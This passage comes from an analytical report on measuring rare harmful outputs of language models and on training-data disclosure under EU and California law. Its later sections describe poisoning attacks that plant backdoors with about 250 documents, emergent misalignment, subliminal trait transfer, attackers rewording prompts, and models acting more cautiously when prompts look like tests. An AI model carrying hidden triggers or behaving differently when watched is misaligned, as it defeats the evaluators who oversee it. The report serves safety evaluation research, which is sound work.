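where s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same relation in slightly different notation. If q is one in 100,000, s is 0.9 and f is one in 10,000, the measured rate is 0.000109, eleven times the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect judge pushes the measured rate up when the true rate is low and down when it is high. Rare harm is the first case.

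An evaluator who knows s and f can either solve the equation for q or move her acceptance threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does the latter, replacing the target rate α with a threshold of f + (s − f) × α. For a target of one in a million and the same judge, the new threshold is 0.0001009. To distinguish this from f, which is 0.0001, she must know f to within 1 percent. That would take about 10,000 observed false alarms, and therefore about 100 million harmless answers that people have labelled correctly.

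*Noisy but Valid* estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of expert labels with a large pool of judge labels. When failures are very rare, a small set of labels doesn't give a precise enough estimate. By the rule of three, if the judge raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless answers, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate f is below about one in 1,000.

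It takes less work for experts to read only the flagged answers. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, 3 million harmless answers produce about 300 false alarms, which one person can read in a few days. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge catches only a share s of harmful answers, a clean test of n answers supports a bound of 3/(s × n), which is 6/n when s is one half. To measure s, the evaluator needs examples of the harmful answers that the judge tends to miss. A second judge may not help find them because, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

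### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model, called the proposal model, that produces harmful ones much more often, and gives each answer a weight that corrects for the difference. Let r(y | x) be the probability of answer y under the proposal model. Then, with p and h as before and the circumstances held fixed,

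q(x) = Σ p(y | x) × h(y) = Σ r(y | x) × [p(y | x) / r(y | x)] × h(y).

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from the proposal model, so the evaluator can estimate it with k such answers y₁ to yₖ:

estimate of q(x) = (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / r(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ).

The weight is the ratio in square brackets. Suppose the true q(x) is 0.001, the proposal model gives harmful answers 20 percent of the time, and every harmful answer has a weight of 0.005. About 100 of 500 draws will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.001. Its standard error is 0.005 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 0.00009. With 500 draws from the tested model, the standard error would be 0.0014, which is larger than q(x), and 61 percent of such tests would find no harmful answers. Reaching the same precision by sampling from the tested model would take about 125,000 draws, 250 times as many.

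Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by altering a copy of each tested model so that it refused less often. This requires access to the model's parameters, so an outsider testing a closed commercial model cannot use the method in its present form. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal model, and most of the resulting estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a smaller saving than in the example above, where all the weights were equal.

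They also tested the method on flattery of the user's opinions and on hallucination, two kinds of misbehaviour that innocent questions can trigger. One question asked about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an invented animal. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the misbehaviour was rarest. The test covered two models and 20 questions for each trait, all chosen because they were likely to trigger the misbehaviour.

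Unequal weights can make the method misleading. Suppose half of the harmful probability, 0.0005, belongs to a kind of answer that the proposal model gives only once in 10,000 draws. Its weight is then 0.0005 / 0.0001 = 5. In 500 draws the evaluator has a 95 percent chance of never seeing such an answer, in which case her estimate will be about 0.0005, half the true value. If she does see one, it adds 5/500 = 0.01 and the estimate is about ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are too low. She can't detect this from the spread of the weights she has seen, because the large weight isn't among them. A low estimate from importance sampling is therefore weaker evidence than a run of plain trials with no harmful answers, for which the rule of three holds however the harmful answers are distributed.

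The comparison with plain sampling can't rule this out for very low probabilities. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.00048 to 0.0018, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling had found nothing. Yet one of their estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to check by counting harmful answers.

### From one wording to many

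An accurate estimate of q(x) for one wording of a request implies little about q(x) for another wording. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated q(x) of Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 0.28 for the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the pattern on a subset of 100 requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst rewordings.

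Some of the rewordings also soften the request. In one original prompt, a customer wants to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into a refund, while the new version asks for help to "proceed legally". A model that complies more often with the second may be reacting to the different request. But meaning can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao cites an experiment in which changes of prompt format alone shifted the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. He adds that this result shows how much behaviour can vary, and that its effect on users depends on how often they use each format.

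If an evaluator has estimated q(x) for a sample of prompts, she can calculate how bad the worst of n new prompts is likely to be. Let F(t) be the share of prompts whose q(x) is at most t. Then

probability that the worst of n prompts exceeds t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If F(t) = 0.999, a thousand new prompts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above t. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70 percent. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests. Also, for any t above the value for the worst prompt in the sample, the estimated F(t) is 1, so the predicted probability is zero.

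### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the sample with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and proceed as follows. They estimate q(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score,

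score = −ln(−ln q(x)),

which rises as q(x) rises. Under the Gumbel assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line at the high end. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a q(x) above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a q(x) above 0.01. At these two points, −ln q(x) is 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two thirds. Extending the line gives 3.07 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.05 for the worst of 100,000, or q(x) of about 0.05 and 0.13. The evaluator would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about one time in eight, although no prompt in her test succeeded more than about one time in a hundred.

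To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which can be calculated in a single pass without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000.

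The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average includes the 72 percent of forecasts that were within one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This is a clear improvement, because an underestimate is the worse mistake for safety.

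They made similar forecasts of the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment is harmful. This chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful output, because many small probabilities add up. Forecasts starting from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in many other words. So in a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated harmful information. The forecasts were still useful, correctly predicting 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt's q(x) would exceed 0.5.

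None of these experiments extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but they have no data at that scale, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which ten prompts happened to be in the test. They list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Without a confidence level, a developer can use the forecast as a warning about a prompt that nobody has found yet, but not as a bound on the risk.

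### Prompts that the test did not represent

All the methods above assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same population, a condition close to exchangeability. If only the proportions of different kinds of prompts differ, the evaluator can correct for it. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see 87 percent correct, and a user with the opposite mix would see 59 percent. An evaluator can also test the difficult kind more often than it occurs in practice and reduce its weight afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling.

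No such correction exists for prompts of a kind that the test left out. If a share u of the real traffic is of that kind, then without further assumptions all of it might fail, and the bound on the average of q(x) becomes

(1 − u) × 3/n + u.

If 1 percent of prompts fall outside the population an evaluator tested, her upper bound on the probability of a harmful output never falls below 1 percent, however many trials she runs. To establish a bound of one in a million, she must know that fewer than one prompt in a million falls outside that population. A backdoor is an extreme case, because the prompts that set it off contain a trigger she has no reason to try.

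Past traffic is the best available guide to future use, and Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from it or from a small trial release. They note that this method does not account for changes in use over time, since people find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do.

Attackers choose their prompts in response to the model's answers, so the average over ordinary traffic doesn't limit their success. They can also repeat a request. If its q(x) is one in 10,000, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. If they also reword it, their success depends on the highest q(x) they can find, which can be much higher than that of the original wording, as the 309 requests above show. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt and left adaptive ones to later work.

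Estimates can also be too low if a model behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. Training on many test-like prompts could cause this without any intention to deceive. The output depends on the text that the model receives, so a real customer's prompt, replayed word for word with its full context, should give the same probabilities in the laboratory as in service. Prompts that an evaluator invents may differ from real ones in ways that she doesn't notice, such as a fictional company name or an unusually tidy description of a dilemma. Tests of agents are more likely to have this problem, because simulated files, websites and colleagues all become part of the text. If a model fails once in a million simulated tasks and once in a thousand real ones, running more simulated tasks will give a more precise estimate of a rate that is a thousand times too low.

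### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers had a version of this debate in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers began using software for flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about one in 10 billion hours. If a system just met this requirement, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. The two concluded that testing could not show that software was this reliable.

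Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run without failure for a time t₀. For her, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for some time without failure, and an observer has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only one half. If we count prompts instead of hours, the chance that the next million outputs will all be harmless after 10,000 harmless ones is about 1 percent. An observer with other good reasons for confidence may expect better odds, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons and only slightly from the test.

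Testing is more feasible for a language model, where the requirement is a rate per prompt. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model may receive many prompts, but a developer can run tests on many machines at once. With 1,000 tests in parallel at ten seconds each, 3 million trials take about eight hours. A bound of one in a billion would take nearly a year, which is expensive but feasible.

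Deciding whether each answer was harmful takes longer. If a person needed one minute per answer, 3 million answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) described a similar shift in conventional software, where faster computers had made very long tests feasible and the main doubts now concerned the test set-up and the procedure for telling right results from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limit that some readers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required.

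Engineers who could not test enough looked for other reasons for confidence, and most of these are weaker for a language model. One such reason is a developer's record with similar products. If n earlier products all met a target and the observer started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful models would give only 11/12, or about 92 percent, and even that assumes the new model resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. They wrote that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software.

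A 2011 article by two engineers treats good engineering practice as evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence for any particular failure rate. A short, carefully checked program may well be free of faults, but a language model that samples its outputs seldom can be, because sampling usually leaves even very unlikely outputs possible.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program can become. They saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. Retraining a language model to remove one harmful answer changes parameters that also affect its other answers, so the developer generally has to start the 3 million trials again.

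## What outsiders can learn about training data

An evaluator who cannot run millions of trials after every change to a model has to choose her test prompts well. She could use the training corpus to decide what to test, but most developers publish only a general description of it.

### What an assessor would want to know

An outside evaluator who could examine a model's training data would start with the sources and their proportions. If only one page in 100,000 is in Welsh, she should test the model in Welsh before anyone relies on it in that language. She would also ask what the developer filtered out, since a list of sources would not show this. A filter that removes pages containing sexual words, for example, may also remove advice on contraception. She would check for synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, because it can pass on that model's mistakes. The fine-tuning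 and reinforcement learning data would show her which dangerous requests the developer taught the model to refuse, and in which languages. She would also need to know whether the corpus contained her test questions, since a model can score well by recalling the answers.

How much an outsider can learn about a model's training data depends on her access. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of the data from access to the data itself. She can learn from a description that the corpus includes medical websites, but she needs to be able to search the corpus to find out whether it includes a particular test question. To judge how well it represents some group of people, she needs a large random sample or the whole corpus.

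A random sample of the training data can show that a kind of document is rare. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen documents is in Welsh, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of all the documents are. That limit is much less reassuring for material that does harm in small amounts, such as documents planted by an attacker, because 0.1 percent of 10 billion documents is 10 million.

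### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers in the United States have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that other products build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which scores each company on 100 indicators, each with a written standard for adequate disclosure. Twenty indicators concern data, including where the company got it, how it was processed and which languages it contains. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six.

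The mean score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM gave enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data, and only IBM let outsiders such as auditors see it. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

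The fall from 58 to 40.69 overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those companies, the mean would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real, however. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish.

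A developer that releases a model's parameters does not necessarily disclose its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released downloadable models, yet they averaged only 30 points.

### The European summaries

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of any new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary must cover all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, but the required detail varies with the type of data.

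| Subject | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The exact number, and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type | Names of smaller ones |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90%, and all individual pages |
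| Licensed data | Whether it used any, and of what type | Names and contents |
| Other private data | A general description, with names if publicly known | Names that are not public |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The amount and the contents |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if on the market | The text itself |
| Filtering | A general account of how it removed illegal content | How it selected data to make the model more capable |

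The EU AI Act's training-data summary is meant mainly to help people exercise legal rights, above all copyright, and it leaves out most of what a risk assessor needs. Providers do not have to report overlap between training data and tests. If a provider's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, it can leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed, which is equivalent to 3 million books of 100,000 tokens each. The size ranges are also too broad to separate current models. Maynard's blog post *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that a small open model with 3 billion parameters and several frontier systems all fall in the top range.

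Outsiders also cannot assume that anyone has checked the entries. The Commission's AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used any specific work.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks. Such a request is only a preliminary step toward a possible investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

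The number of summaries has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five as of 12 January 2026. A few weeks later, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that none of the leading developers had published one. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80. The list is undated but must be from late September 2026 or later, because it includes Claude Opus 5.5. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, had graded 64 of the summaries for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

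Fully open projects received the best grades for transparency and usefulness. The models of the French company Pleias got A or A+ on both, and the first version of Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, got A and A+. Among the frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. The lab also listed 46 models for which it found no summary, though in its preliminary judgement they needed one. It may have missed some summaries, since there is no central register and the lab describes finding them as its biggest difficulty.

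The growth from five to 80 in the months around the start of enforcement suggests that the legal duty worked, at least in getting documents published. But the grades are weak evidence of risk, because a model with an A+ summary may fail more often than one with a C. The better summary would only help an evaluator work out where the model fails.

### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, but not the contents. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, the summary must cover the datasets' sources, owners and approximate size, when the developer collected the data and how it modified them. It must also state whether the datasets include personal data or protected works.

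AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own, so California's attorney general would have to act under the state's general law on unfair competition. Shen and colleagues put the maximum penalty under that general law at $2,500 per violation. They also point out that AB 2013 prescribes no standard format, which makes the summaries hard to monitor or compare.

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later.

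### Recovering data from the model itself

Even without information from the developer, outsiders can look for traces of the training data in a model's outputs. The simplest method is extraction, in which they give the model the opening of a document and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

A model can have learned a passage well and still fail this test. Token probabilities multiply, so if the model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the passage in about 60 percent of attempts. At 0.9 per token it will succeed about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 practically never. But 0.5 may be far higher than the probability the model would give the same tokens if it had never been trained on the text.

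A failed attempt to extract a document from a model is weak evidence that the document was absent from the training data, because even deliberate attempts recover only part of that data, as Shen and colleagues note. A successful extraction is much stronger evidence that the document was present, but it is not proof. Shen and colleagues also cite work in which models generated specific passages verbatim although the passages were not in the training data. Even when a passage was in the training data, the model may have learned it from a different document, such as a review that quotes the first page of a novel.

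Membership inference looks for fainter traces. The tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a document, from which she calculates the average loss:

average loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

A model's loss on a document is low when it predicts the document well. This may be because the model trained on the document or because the document is predictable, like a standard lease. An outsider therefore sets a threshold for the loss by comparing the document with similar ones that the model has not seen.

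Suppose her test flags 20 percent of the documents that were in the corpus and 5 percent of those that were not. If one in ten of the documents she tests was in the corpus, the share of flagged documents that really were is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.31.

A single flag is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. Testing many documents from one source works better. A newspaper that tests 1,000 of its articles would expect about 50 flags if the developer had trained on none of them and about 200 if it had trained on all of them, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

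That conclusion depends on the 5 percent, which is hard to measure without the corpus. The newspaper needs articles that the model cannot have seen, such as those it published after training ended. But the model predicts these less well than older articles because they mention new people and events. The older articles would therefore look like training data even if the developer had never used them.

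Both methods also require the tester to have the document already. They can help an author who suspects that a company trained on her book, but are much less useful to an evaluator who wants to discover what she has overlooked. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported all its data when nobody knows which omissions to test for.

If the developer publishes the corpus, outsiders can search it for text that matches the model's outputs. When a model states a wrong drug dose, a search for the same run of words may find a web page with the same mistake. But finding the page does not prove that it caused the error. The model may have learned the wrong dose from other pages that word it differently. An invented court case may match nothing, because the model assembled it from the general pattern of thousands of real ones.

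To establish a cause, a researcher would have to know what the model would have done without the document. In the notation used so far,

influence of document d on prompt x = q(x) after training on the whole corpus − q(x) after training on the corpus without d.

Calculating a document's influence exactly means retraining the model without that document. Nobody can afford to do this for every document in a large model's training data, so researchers use approximations. Even the exact figure can mislead. If two pages contain the same false dose and either is enough to teach it, removing only one changes nothing. Each page then has an influence of zero, even though removing both would prevent the mistake.

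### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) says that OpenAI published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3 but nothing comparable for GPT-4, and attributes the change across the industry to competition. xAI made a similar argument in California, claiming that its datasets are trade secrets. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not shown what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without going to court.

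Their example counters the objection to high-level summaries but not the objection to fuller disclosure, because the proportions and filters that would help an evaluator most are also what a competitor would most like to copy. Confidential access would avoid much of this conflict, and IBM already gives it to auditors. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists independent audits and record-keeping duties among the options the Commission has sought views on, though to protect copyright holders rather than to improve safety.

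Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from disclosing their training data more than competition does. Anthropic settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to violate the California law 600,000 times to owe as much. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule, because an honest summary could give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. Using auditors who promise confidentiality would not fully remove this fear, because a court might still order the developer to hand over the auditors' findings.

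California legislators have been considering AB 412, a bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this is not feasible because the information often does not exist. The objection is serious for copyright, because it can be impossible to establish who owns a random web page, but an evaluator asking about languages, subjects or filters does not need to know who owns each page.

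Developers may not know their own data well, either. According to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the British data protection regulator found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data. The evaluator would then still be uncertain even if the company answered all her questions honestly.

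xAI has also argued that consumers do not care about training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply with the case of a widely used image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The public learned of it only because outsiders could examine the dataset. Few customers would have thought to ask, so their lack of interest is a poor guide to whether disclosure is useful.

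### What a complete list would leave open

If a developer published its entire training set of ten trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion English words, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 57,000 years to read it. A computer can search the text far faster, but someone has to decide what to search for.

The evaluator would also need to know how the developer used the data. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give some examples more weight during training, so a model may be fair or biased whether or not its data were representative. Two developers could train on the same list of documents and produce models that fail on different prompts.

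If 900 pages in the corpus give the right dose of a drug and 100 give a wrong one, the model might state the wrong dose in 10 percent of its answers. It might instead learn the dose given by most pages and never state the wrong one, or state the wrong one only when a question resembles the style of the 100 bad pages. Later fine-tuning might have taught it to refer all such questions to a pharmacist. The page counts are the same in every case, but q(x) for a particular question could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. With the corpus, the evaluator would know to ask about this drug in the style of the bad pages, but she would still have to run the model to find out how often it gets the dose wrong.

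## How undisclosed data produces failures that tests miss

An evaluator can guess that a model may get an obscure drug dose wrong, and test for it, without seeing the training data. She has no similar way to guess at other failures. An attacker may have planted documents in the data, training on one subject may have changed the model's answers on others, a fact may appear only once among trillions of tokens, or the data may include her own test questions.

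### Backdoors

To create a backdoor, an attacker needs documents in the training corpus that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, which strangers can edit. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents mixed in. The documents were meant to teach a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity,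 which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was then visibly broken.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more planted documents. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. Larger models would then be easier to attack, because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant the same number of documents.

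The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking string, and they scored about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks.

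Ordinary tests would therefore find nothing wrong. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, and a test of 3 million prompts will almost certainly miss the right one. Near misses have no effect, so the tester can't work toward the trigger step by step either.

Reading a sample of the corpus would not help much. If the other documents are about as long as the planted ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the 260-billion-token corpus contains about 155 million documents and one in 620,000 is planted. An auditor would have to read 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a planted one.

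The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has shown that a few hundred documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in those, or to plant one that triggers complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study shows that planting a backdoor may take few documents, but it is not evidence that any commercial model has one.

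### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also acquire unexpected behaviour without an attacker. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial tips might become hostile when someone asks about a family quarrel. Researchers typically test for this by asking the fine-tuned model about other subjects and having a judge score its answers.

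Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that earlier studies found it across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It even appeared with rank-one LoRA, the smallest form of a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's original parameters. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to replicate the effect in 12 open-weight models. Only two became misaligned consistently across training runs, and such results were concentrated among the largest models.

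*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A small number of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of a difference in response length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could make the same model misaligned, repair it and make it misaligned again.

The way misalignment is measured adds to the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the misalignment score for identical outputs changed substantially with the judge or the threshold, and the score did not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. If a model gives bad answers 8 percent of the time after harmful training and 5 percent after the matched harmless training, only the 3-point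 difference can be attributed to the harmful content.

Several explanations of emergent misalignment start from what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes the effect to a pre-existing part of the model's internal representation, which narrow fine-tuning brings into use. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read each evaluation question. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the answer to that question would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by their link to misalignment. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model,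 although this does not prove that the heads there do the same thing.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, which questions the model gets wrong depends partly on pre-training, about which outsiders know very little. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model knows its own few thousand examples and would naturally test the model on their subject, but some of the damage may appear in other subjects.

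Countermeasures against misalignment can make the remaining misalignment harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three countermeasures that developers use in production. They reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only when the context contained certain triggers, some of which were entirely innocent prompts. The result resembles a backdoor, except that nobody knows the trigger because nobody planted it.

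### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often make a smaller or cheaper model by distillation, which means training it (the student) on the outputs of another model (the teacher). In a 2026 *Nature* article, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data that never mention them. They named this subliminal learning and studied it for both harmless preferences and misalignment.

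Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the study on open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list. They fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student learned from lists from a teacher that had not been given the instruction. Finally, they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

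The student's preference often shifted towards the teacher's. The researchers also tested preferences for actors and politicians, and some of the shifts were large. The control version of the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, compared with about 78 percent for the version trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump.

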